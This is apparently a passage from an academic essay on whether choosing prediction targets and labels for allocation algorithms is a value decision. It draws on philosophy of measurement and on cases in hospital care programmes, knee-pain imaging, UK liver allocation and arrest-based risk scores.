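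"Health need" on its own fits Gallie's theory less well, because being ill isn't an achievement and the two sides don't defer to any original example of need. Anyone using the theory here has to apply it to the question of who should get help rather than who is ill.

Gallie argues that evidence can justify a wavering person in changing sides even if it doesn't convince everyone else, so he doesn't think these disputes are just clashes of taste. Someone who only slightly favoured need over benefit might reasonably switch on learning that the programme would give A just one more healthy month. A committed supporter of A could agree that this figure matters and still support A.

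His theory gives much less support to the claim that every choice of target ranks contested goods. He describes essentially contested concepts as one important group among others, and the group doesn't include "painted in oils". Some moral appraisals, he writes, "command universal assent, but by no means all do so". In a footnote, he allows that a concept could meet the first three conditions and still stop being contested, if experience led everyone to prefer one description of it. Only the fourth condition, that the achievement keeps changing unpredictably, makes this unlikely. A target can therefore be complex and value-laden without being contested forever.

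### Empirical claims with values inside them

A more recent argument deals with scientific claims and fits prediction more closely. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), calls a claim "mixed" if it meets two conditions. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. (Prudential judgements are about what is good for a person.)

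"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers need to decide what well-being is, however much data they collect on commuters. Some psychologists define it as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, some as satisfaction with one's life, and others as functioning well. The definition limits what researchers can find. Those who survey life satisfaction can't detect that a constant complainer's life is going well, and those who measure emotions can't detect that a tortured artist is doing well.

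The same applies to claims about health need. Alexandrova cites the World Health Organization's 1946 definition, under which health includes complete mental and social well-being as well as the absence of disease. A count of chronic conditions covers only part of that. A hospital that used this definition could rank its patients differently without correcting any of their records.

One way to keep values out of a claim is to make it conditional. In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between appraising something, which endorses an ideal, and estimating how far it has the features that the ideal requires. On his approach, a scientist could take no position on what need is and still report that if need means the number of chronic conditions, one patient has more need than another.

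Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the "if". Scientists can't study every definition of well-being that philosophers and religious traditions have offered, and choosing a few means judging which are plausible. They can't simply adopt their community's definition, because its members disagree. She adds that value judgements keep coming up during the research, for instance when researchers studying children have to separate healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. This makes it hard to fix the goal first and measure afterwards.

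Her reply is even stronger for a care programme than for a scientific journal. A journal can print three conditional findings and let readers choose among them, but the programme has only one place to fill, so its software has to rank someone first.

Like Gallie, Alexandrova thinks that facts can improve value judgements. For example, developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happened to orphans who grew up in institutions. Her argument therefore leaves measurement a role in choosing a target, since it suggests that scientists often learn what to value and how to measure it at the same time.

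She also worries that mixed claims can go wrong in two ways. Scientists commit "imposition" when they use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and "inattention" when they don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She reports that a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means.

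Technical checks can make inattention worse. In a blog post, *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. Even very close agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that they are based on a good conception of well-being.

She proposes that scientists uncover the values in their measures, check whether those values hold up across the relevant disagreements, and consult the people concerned. In another post, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that the field's legitimacy depends on this sort of openness, not on getting well-being "right".

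### How developers choose targets in practice

If choosing a target is a value decision, it helps to know who makes it and how. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas watched a corporate data science team for eighteen months and published their fieldwork in 2019. According to the summary in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), the team kept reformulating its task as it discovered which data it could get and which outcomes a model could predict. The team negotiated its final target, balancing the original goal against these constraints.

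Guerdan, Saxena and their co-authors interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They asked about past projects and also set each person a hypothetical problem, such as choosing an outcome to identify students at academic risk. The data scientists wanted a valid target, but also one that was simple, predictable and portable between institutions, and that required little time and data. The table shows how some of them gave up a little validity for each of these other four qualities.

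| What the data scientist gained | What he or she did |
| --- | --- |
| Simplicity | Used a single outcome for student "engagement" instead of a model combining several, because colleagues distrusted the combined model |
| Predictability | Switched from heart complications of diabetes to kidney complications, because the heart complications were hard to predict |
| Portability | Used coarse information about animals' health so that a model would work in different veterinary clinics |
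| Resources | Estimated pupils' reading ability from an early lesson in tutoring software, to avoid giving them more tests |

The data scientists tended to compromise on validity first. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One would proceed only if the model's AUC was at least 0.7, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. Validity doesn't reduce to a single number like this, so they treated it more flexibly, especially when the stakes seemed low.

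Some of these decisions do rank goods. A programme that looked for kidney complications would help different patients from one that looked for heart complications, and in this case the choice between them depended on the model's performance. (The project demonstrated a new method, and the data scientist said that a clinical tool would need more care.) The person who avoided extra reading tests accepted a worse label for an explicit reason, that testing takes time away from pupils' education.

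Another participant wanted to predict new students' "work ethic" and calculated the difference between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. The measure had some predictive validity. It was closely associated with which students stayed and graduated, and students who scored low on it seemed more willing to copy homework. But describing someone's work ethic also implies praise or blame, and a student's grades might fall short because of a job after school or an illness at home. A claim that some programme improves work ethic would be mixed in Alexandrova's sense, even if the calculation behind it were perfect.

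The interviews are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they may seem. The sample is small and came from the researchers' professional networks. More importantly, a team that drops a better measure because nobody has time to explain it is compromising, and a supporter of the measurement view can reply that more time and data would have made the compromise unnecessary. The interviews do support the worry about inattention, since data scientists often decide which harm or ability a system will track while trying to solve a problem with the data.

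### Systems that fail by their own standards

*Against Predictive Optimization* makes a broader case against using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and basing decisions about them on the predictions. Its four authors reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of them closely, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection. They raise seven objections:

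- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
- the label differs from the construct
- the training data come from a different population
- people's futures are hard to predict
- errors fall unequally on different groups
- people can't effectively contest the results
- people change their behaviour to get a better score

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases.

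According to the objection about labels, there will always be some mismatch between the construct and what developers measure, since they can rarely observe the construct directly. But this is a claim about measurement, and someone who thought that everybody agreed on the right target could accept it. The paper's overall thesis, that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, doesn't depend on premise 3 either.

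The paper's discussion of Covid-19 vaccines does bear on premise 3. When vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials used broad categories to set priority, although they could have ranked everyone by predicted risk of death. Age was a factor because it strongly predicted risk. Health workers also got early access, partly because of their exposure and partly as a reward for the danger they had already faced. Essential workers got priority because they kept the economy running. Officials were evidently weighing several goods, and a prediction of death rates would have captured only one of them.

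The paper's other allocation example is less clear. American officials once considered allocating kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant, a benefit target like the one that selects B. They rejected the score, but the reasons the paper gives are mostly about prediction and incentives. The score would have put two patients in the wrong order about 32% of the time, and it might have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant. A more accurate score would have removed the first problem without settling whether benefit should come before need.

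### From some targets to every target

The examples show that people dispute some targets, including important ones, but not that they dispute all of them. *Against Predictive Optimization* borrows an example from economists who favour prediction, in which someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know whether it will rain. People differ in how much they mind getting wet, but they mean the same thing by rain and can all use the same forecast. The paper argues that few policy problems are like this, usually because a good decision also requires knowing what an intervention would do. That may well be right, but it would still leave a few policy problems with undisputed targets.

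A defender of premise 3 could reply that even the weather forecaster put one good ahead of another by choosing to predict rain rather than pollen. In this sense every choice of target does reflect values. But Alexandrova separates the values that set a research agenda from the values inside a mixed claim, because people can have political reasons to study something without building those reasons into its definition. The reply also makes the normative view much less interesting, because if forecasting rain counts as a contested value decision, we learn nothing particular about the hospital by calling its use of cost a value decision.

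Technical targets often involve small value judgements. Doctors may agree on how to measure blood sugar, but choosing the level at which to diagnose diabetes means trading missed cases against false alarms. The normative view therefore applies more widely than one might expect. Still, a threshold is contested only if informed people disagree about it, and for some thresholds they may not.

Disagreement alone doesn't establish Premise 3 either, because the premise requires disagreements that would continue after both sides had the facts. Two managers might argue over A and B only because one of them believes that the sickest patients always benefit most. Showing them the table would end that argument.

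People who disagree about the best target can still agree that another is bad. Suppose the hospital's software gave the place to a fourth patient, D, who will lose one healthy month with or without it and whose care would save no money. D ranks last on need, benefit and savings, so people can see that the software is wrong without ranking those three goods. Total cost was a partial example in the hospital study, where it outperformed the other two labels only at finding total costs.

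Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but a narrower version is hard to reject. When a system allocates something scarce and the defensible targets select different people, choosing a target often ranks goods that informed people rank differently. To apply this to a particular system, someone has to show that its defensible targets select different people. For the care programme, that means finding out how many patients are like A and B. The hospital study doesn't show this, because it measured how ill patients were and what they cost, but not how much each gained from the programme.

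## Can choosing a goal be separated from measuring it?

A natural compromise between the two views is to split label choice into two steps. People would first choose a goal, which is a question of values, and researchers would then measure how closely a label tracks it, which is a question of fact. A hospital might debate whether need or benefit should come first, but once it had chosen need, cost would simply be a poor measure of it.

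### Fair predictions and just decisions

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, develop a detailed version of this division for institutions that have more candidates than places, loans or organs. In the prediction step, the institution uses what it knows about a candidate to estimate something it can't yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. In the decision step, it applies a rule to the estimate to accept or reject the candidate. They treat fairness as a property of the predictions and justice as a property of the rule, which leaves "little room for moral debate at the prediction step".

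They define predictions as fair if the errors are unrelated to any feature of the candidates, including features the law doesn't protect. An algorithm that consistently underestimated left-handed people would be unfair, because people who need support from the only employment agency can't take their case elsewhere. A rule is just if it follows a well-justified principle, and the article discusses equality, desert, need and efficiency without saying which should take priority. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay might follow a just rule but still treat women unfairly if its algorithm underestimated their chances of repaying.

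One of their examples shows the appeal of the division. A university department predicts each researcher's future h-index, a number based on citations of their papers. The department could interview the job candidates with the highest predictions because they deserve it, or offer career support to the staff with the lowest because they need it. People who disagree about whether merit or need matters more can still agree on how accurate the predictions are.

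This works because desert and need happen to use the same forecast. A department that cared about efficiency would instead have to predict how much the support would raise each person's h-index. A department therefore has to choose a principle before the prediction as well as after it. Kuppler and colleagues accept this, since their procedure starts with choosing a principle and translating it into something measurable.

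Their fairness test compares predictions with recorded values, so it can't detect a mistake in that translation. The article uses a separate check on every step from principle to prediction to find such mistakes. It treats the hospital's use of spending as a bad translation of need, and the use of arrests to count repeat offences as a bad recording of a criterion already chosen.

The division also makes clear where to correct for past discrimination. If employers discriminate against women, an accurate forecast will give women a lower chance of finding work. Kuppler and colleagues would leave the forecast alone and let the agency compensate women in its decision rule. The forecast would still show women's lower chances, but this approach helps them only if the agency writes such a rule and doesn't just rank people by the forecast.

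Jacobs and Wallach make a similar distinction when discussing COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists objected that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. The manufacturer replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at the same rate. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that arguing in statistics hid a choice of values from the people it affected. They add that values also enter into measurement itself, even after a goal has been chosen.

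### Applying a concept and approving of it

The compromise has an older philosophical basis. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), Ernest Nagel distinguishes appraising judgements, which evaluate something, from characterising judgements, which estimate how far something fits a description.

His example is anaemia. To decide whether an animal is anaemic, a physiologist has to compare its red blood cell count with a normal one. This takes judgement, because "normal" is vague when the count varies with age and altitude. But the physiologist doesn't have to think that anaemia is bad, so people can characterise something without appraising it. Appraising, however, often depends on characterising, since someone who deplores the animal's anaemia must already believe that it is anaemic.

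Nagel admits that many words describe and evaluate at once. A sociologist who calls an act cruel both describes and condemns it, as does a physicist who calls a pump inefficient. Nagel thinks separating the description from the evaluation is often inconvenient but always possible in principle.

Nagel's distinction fits the care programme well. In the example with three patients and one place, a manager who wants to give the place to B can agree that A is the most ill. The distinction fits less well when people disagree about the description itself. If one manager counts loneliness as part of health need and another doesn't, both characterise patients correctly by their own standards, but they still have to choose a standard. The distinction shows that choosing a goal and measuring it are different judgements, but it doesn't show that a team can finish one before starting the other.

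### Targets in a world nobody has observed

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, puts more distance between a goal and a record than the simple compromise suggests. He describes a chain with four links:

1. the target, as the people making the decision define it
2. the intended label, which is some actual fact, such as whether a patient died or has a disease
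3. the actual label, which is the available evidence of that fact, such as a test result
4. the recorded data

A clerk who enters a positive test as negative makes a data-acquisition error, between the last two links. A test that misses a disease creates an error between the actual label and the intended one, and Tal reserves the term "label bias" for errors of this kind. Target specification bias is a mismatch between the intended label and the target. It can remain when every test is right and every record is correct. (In the broader sense of the term, all of these can be label bias.)

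Tal illustrates this with a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. His neural network predicted deaths well, but a simpler program trained on the same records associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Nobody had miscounted the deaths, but a hospital that followed the predictions might have sent asthma patients home.

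The doctors wanted to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care, but the records came from a hospital where care differed between patients. Invented figures show how much outcomes under equal care can differ from the recorded ones.

| | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with asthma, all given intensive care | 15% | 5% | 5% |
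| Other patients, all given ordinary care | 10% | 6% | 10% |

A model trained on the records would rank the asthma patients as safer. More records from the same hospital would confirm the ranking, because its doctors would keep treating asthma patients differently.

Tal thinks many medical targets are counterfactual in this way, meaning they concern what would happen under conditions that differ from the real ones. Doctors choosing a treatment want to compare patients under the same treatment. Doctors deciding whom to test want to know who has a disease, not whom the present system will diagnose. The hospital study's count of chronic conditions has the same weakness, because it reflects differences in the care patients received.

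Hospitals often can't produce the missing data. Giving every pneumonia patient identical care would mean withholding extra treatment from those with asthma, which would be unethical. So researchers have to infer the answer from existing records, using assumptions about how doctors chose treatments.

Tal finds support in metrology, the science of measurement, for the idea that a target can be measured even if it can't be observed. Physicists define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, but no laboratory has such an atom. Over a dozen of the world's best atomic clocks each depart slightly from the definition. Physicists estimate these departures, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating how the clock would run at zero density, and they report the remaining uncertainty.

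The comparison is less reassuring about who defines the target, because physicists have agreed on the conditions in their definition, while "risk of death, other things being equal" doesn't specify which things to hold equal. In the table, asthma patients are at greater risk if everyone gets ordinary care and at slightly lower risk if everyone gets intensive care. Here the purpose determines which level of care to assume, since doctors deciding whom to admit need to know what would happen without intensive care.

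A forecast's purpose doesn't always settle how to specify its target. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives alone and is more likely to die if the hospital sends her home. A forecast that holds home circumstances equal gives both patients the same risk, while one that doesn't gives her a higher risk, so she gets the bed. A manager who understands need as severity of illness would specify the first forecast, and one who understands it as the danger of going home would specify the second. Tal expects that patients, doctors, administrators and insurers will sometimes specify the same target differently, and recommends consulting them about what they want to predict.

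His argument still allows goal and measurement to be separated. Once people have said which conditions to hold equal, how patients would fare under them is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. But his argument makes the separation harder to apply, because naming a goal such as "survival" isn't enough to define a target. Some of the remaining choices look like technical details, and a data scientist may make them without noticing that they affect how patients are ranked.

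### How sure is sure enough?

Another objection is that even after the goal and the target are settled, handling the evidence requires value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

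A little algebra shows how it applies to a label. Let p be the probability that a patient has high need, M the harm of missing a patient who does, and F the harm of flagging one who doesn't. Flagging the patient does less expected harm than not flagging if

(1 − p)·F < p·M

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a patient is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 10%. A patient with a 30% chance of high need would be a "no" under the first threshold and a "yes" under the second, on the same evidence.

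Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to others. One reason is that they often can't know what the decision will be. *A Historical Perspective on Values* (Franco, 2024) recounts Jeffrey's point that a claim such as "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify the vaccine's use. A laboratory might supply the same batch to a clinic and to animal researchers. A mistake would be much worse in the clinic, so the two customers would need different thresholds for accepting the claim, but both could use the same probability.

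Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough. A supporter of Jeffrey can answer that being 30% confident isn't the same as accepting a further claim about one's confidence. This seems right, but researchers also have to choose a statistical model and decide when to stop checking the data, and they can't attach a probability to every such choice.

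Nagel offers a more limited defence. He grants that deciding from tests on guinea pigs whether a batch of medicine is toxic involves weighing human lives against the manufacturer's losses. But he denies that all research is like this, since a sociologist estimating how many marriages are childless may have nothing at stake except getting the answer right. His defence is of little help to the designers of a care programme, because their measurements lead directly to decisions about patients.

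Jeffrey's reply fits predictive software better than it fits most science, because the software usually produces a score and someone else sets the threshold. With the hospital software in the 2019 study, for example, the health system could have lowered the threshold for automatic enrolment from the 97th percentile to the 90th without recalculating anyone's score.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that inductive risk also arises earlier in research, when scientists classify ambiguous evidence. Doctors often have to do this when they record the diagnoses that models use as labels. Suppose doctors at one hospital record a disease when they think it at least 10% likely, and doctors at another wait until it is 50% likely. Models trained on the two sets of records will give different scores to identical patients. Each score will look like a neutral probability of disease, but it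 is the probability that a doctor would diagnose the disease, which depends on how the doctor weighs missed diagnoses against false ones.

Hospitals could avoid some of this by asking doctors to record how confident they are, or by telling them which threshold to use. The managers who chose the goal could also say how they weigh missed cases against false alarms, and the people measuring it could follow those instructions. Because of inductive risk, naming a goal doesn't settle every value question, but choosing a goal can still be separated from measuring it if the goal specifies how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the others. In practice, nobody can foresee every ambiguous case, so the people who create the labels will still make some value judgements themselves.

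### Do a measurement's consequences affect its validity?

The division would fail more directly if a measurement's accuracy couldn't be judged apart from its social effects. Jacobs and Wallach list "consequential validity" as one of seven aspects of validity. To assess it, a developer asks how using the measurements changes the world and whether people want to live in that changed world.

The idea that a measure's consequences are part of its validity comes from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, concedes that consequences are "not obviously a part of validity", partly because the term suggests a moral assessment. She then gives Messick's argument for including them, which is that the way people define a measure affects how they use it, and using it changes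 both the thing they set out to measure and how they understand it.

Many American school districts, for example, rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores and used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, some schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers taught to the test. The ratings would then give less information about teaching than they once had. Anyone who wanted to measure teaching accurately would have to account for this, whatever they thought of the policy.

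Another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. A kitchen designer who sets a worktop's height by a customer's standing height may make it unusable for a customer in a wheelchair. The outcome is bad, but the designer measured standing height correctly and used it for the wrong purpose. Opponents of consequential validity want to keep such cases separate from measurement errors. James Popham, an expert on educational testing, argued in 1997 that testers should study the consequences of their tests without making them part of validity. If consequences counted toward validity, two people who agreed on everything a test measured could disagree about whether it was valid because they disagreed about the policy that used it.

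Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "valid". Under Messick's broad definition, establishing that a label is valid requires value judgements. But a developer can still report separately how closely the label tracks its target, how using the label changes that relationship, and what harm or good it does. The first two reports are factual, and people with different values can accept them. Choosing a goal can therefore still be separated from measuring it under the broad definition, although simply calling a label "valid" may include an unstated judgement about its use.

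Messick's point about understanding is harder to accommodate. After ten years of rating teachers by test scores, a school district may come to think of good teaching as whatever raises those scores. The ratings would then match the district's goal better than before, even though neither the ratings nor the teaching had improved. To detect this, someone has to keep a record of the original goal and ask whether people changed it for a good reason.

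### Wrong for a stated goal

Choosing a goal can be separated from measuring it if people state the goal precisely enough. A label can then be a wrong measure of that goal even if other people reject the goal. Nagel applies the same reasoning to economics. Economists may never agree on whether society should guarantee everyone security from want, but with enough evidence they can agree that a purely competitive market won't provide it.

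A target can be contested and still be measured. Jacobs and Wallach note that researchers in some traditions won't assess a measure's content until everyone agrees on what the construct means, while others only require researchers to say which meaning they are using. They prefer the second approach because researchers often want to measure contested things. But the stated meaning isn't itself a finding. Franco reports that the philosopher Herbert Feigl thought scientists could define value terms empirically, much as doctors do with "healthy", and then use them to make factual judgements. No experiment could test those definitions, though, and scientists could always choose others.

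In the hospital case, managers who wanted to help the sickest patients and those who wanted to save money could therefore agree that total cost was the wrong label but still disagree about who should get a place.

Before anyone tests the label, a hospital can write down its goal, including which conditions to hold equal and how much worse it is to miss a patient than to enrol one unnecessarily. Otherwise, a manufacturer could answer any evidence of bias by saying that cost had been the goal all along.

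## How can one tell a bad measurement from a disputed goal?

People who argue about a label often don't know whether they disagree about measurement or about the goal. For example, one manager may say that cost is a poor guide to illness, while another says that hospitals have budgets. One can test this by asking whether they would still choose different labels if they knew every candidate quantity exactly for every person, including how ill each patient is, how much the programme would help and what the care would cost. If they would, at least part of their dispute is about the goal; otherwise, it was about measurement.

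A hospital could run a version of this test in an afternoon:

1. List the quantities that anyone in the dispute thinks relevant, in terms specific enough to record. "Days in severe pain next year" will do, but "health need" won't, because people may mean different things by it.
2. Invent some patients and fill in all the quantities, including how each patient would fare with and without treatment.
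3. Ask each person separately which patients should come first.
4. Where the answers differ, look for real patients who resemble the disputed ones.

The third step asks about patients because two managers can name different labels and still pick the same people.

### What the test can miss

People may not know what they would choose. A manager who has only worked with cost reports may have no settled view about need and benefit, and give one answer today and another next week. People can also answer strategically, so it is better to ask them before they know which label helps whom.

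New facts can also change goals. For example, a manager who prioritises patients by need might switch to prioritising them by expected benefit after learning how little the sickest patients gain. The information would then end the dispute by changing the manager's goal, without improving the measurement of his original one.

The test also hides disagreements about which mistakes are worse. Two doctors who set different thresholds for flagging a patient would agree if they had perfect information, so the test classifies their dispute as one about measurement. But hospitals never have perfect information, so in practice the doctors are disagreeing about values. Anyone who uses the test should therefore ask separately how bad each kind of mistake is.

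### The hospital software

The hospital case involves both a bad measurement and a disputed goal. With perfect information, a manager who wanted to help the sickest patients and one who wanted to save money would both stop using total cost as the label, so that choice is a measurement problem. They would still disagree about whom to enrol because their goals differ.

The test also helps with the manufacturer's revised index, which combined predicted health with predicted cost. Here, the test is whether its designers would have kept cost in the index if they had known everyone's health exactly. They would have dropped it if they had included it only because spending gives some information about illness that diagnoses miss. If they would have kept it, they also wanted the programme to save money.

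### Knee pain and X-rays

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan, tested another explanation, that the standard grade misses some of what is wrong inside these knees. The grade, called Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

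The team had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each observation paired an X-ray with a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100, based on the patient's answers about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The team trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone and tested it on 1,295 patients held out of the training data.

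The network therefore gives two patients with identical X-rays the same score, even if they report different levels of pain. It was trained with pain as the label, but its score reflects only the part of pain that can be predicted from the image.

The table shows how many points worse the disadvantaged group's pain was on average, first overall and then among patients with the same grade or the same network score.

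| Groups compared | Overall gap | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The improvement came partly from the better label and partly from training on data that included the patients whom the old label had served badly. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with about 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

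The choice could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a new knee. The team simulated a rule that offered surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe disease. When they defined severe disease by the network's score instead of the grade, and kept the number of knees counted as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

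Whether pain is a better label than damage depends on the goal. Suppose a surgeon knew exactly how damaged each knee was, how much it hurt, how much of the pain came from the knee and how much pain an operation would relieve. If her goal were to relieve pain, she would choose patients by how much the operation would help and ignore both the grade and the network. Both are proxies for that relief, so for her, which one is better is a question of measurement. A scientist testing a drug to rebuild cartilage might care only about the damage. His goal is different, but it doesn't conflict with the surgeon's, because each can use a different label.

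Better evidence could answer much of the surgeon's question, but the study doesn't answer it. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the team attributed the extra pain to the knee without giving a causal explanation. Nobody knows which features of the X-rays the network used. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers didn't observe whether the newly eligible patients would do well after surgery.

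Knee X-rays can also reveal things unrelated to knees. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models on images from the same public collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did better than chance, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, presumably by picking up patterns related to who the patients were or where they had their X-rays. A network trained to predict pain could use similar patterns.

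Pierson and her colleagues checked for such shortcuts. The network's score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education. When they tested the network on clinics left out of its training, its score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Shortcuts therefore probably don't explain the whole result, but they could explain some of the 43%.

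In the slide presentation *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan pairs this study with the hospital one under the heading "Choice of label dictates outcome" and calls the pain score the "ground truth". Patients are the best authority on how much their knees hurt, but not on why, and the surgeon needs to know both.

If operations were scarce, perfect information would not settle the whole dispute, because surgeons would still have to choose between the patients in the most pain and those whose pain an operation would relieve most.

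### Who should get a liver?

Britain deliberately changed its goal for allocating livers in 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre then offered them to patients by estimated need. The new national scheme scores most patients by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one. It applies mainly to livers from brain-dead donors.

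Need and benefit favour different people. In modelling based on patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, median severity was 56 on the British scale both for those aged 60 or over and for those aged 25 to 49. But the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger, mainly because the older patients were expected to die much sooner without a transplant (after 263 days, against 861). These benefit predictions may be inaccurate because they rely on limited follow-up. The hospital study had no comparable evidence that the two targets select different patients.

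Part of the age difference comes from the way the score measures benefit. It counts survival only over the first five years. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a patient group objected in 2015, before the scheme began, that this would understate how much younger patients gain. Invented figures show how:

| | Years alive without a transplant | Years alive with one | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
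| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger patient | 2 | 25 | 23 | 3 |
| Older patient | 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The younger patient gains far more life but gets the lower score. An official who wanted to maximise years of life, and knew how long everyone would live, would drop the five-year limit, so for that official the limit is a measurement error. Another official might defend the limit as a goal, keeping it even with perfect information, because she thought everyone had an equal claim to the next five years, whatever their age.

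Removing the limit wouldn't end the dispute either. The younger patient would then come first, and someone who prioritizes need would object that the older patient has only a year to live. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the official description, says that the change should increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The officials in the example can't do both with one liver, and the description doesn't rank the two aims.

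The measured effects so far are modest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Before the change, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. These figures are relevant to the aim of reducing deaths on the list, but they can't show whether the scheme increased the total years of life gained, which would take decades to observe.

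In May 2023, after discussion by two committees, officials also changed the score itself. They stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer. Committees can have either kind of reason for such a decision. They might suspect that admission depends on local hospital practice as well as illness, which is a worry about measurement and would disappear if they knew everyone's prospects exactly. Or they might think it unfair to rank patients by where they are being treated, whatever that predicts.

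### Arrest and offending

The risk scores that American courts use when deciding on bail, sentences and parole usually predict new arrests, not new offences. Arrest is an especially poor proxy for offences that police find by looking for them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research finding that the concentration of police in certain areas of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. It also cites a rare case in which researchers could estimate the true behaviour. They used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

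Many researchers therefore prefer to test risk scores against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether these arrests are a fairer label, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

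| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

This gap is the reverse of the one in drug arrests, and much of it comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each area, but across both areas combined, the arrest rate is 15 points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders.

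A risk score trained on arrests would reflect these differences. Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. The chance of arrest is 0.40 × 0.54 = 22% for the person in Nashville and 0.40 × 0.26 = 10% for the person in Memphis. A score that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. For a similar reason, it would underestimate the danger from people likely to commit rape, which seldom leads to arrest.

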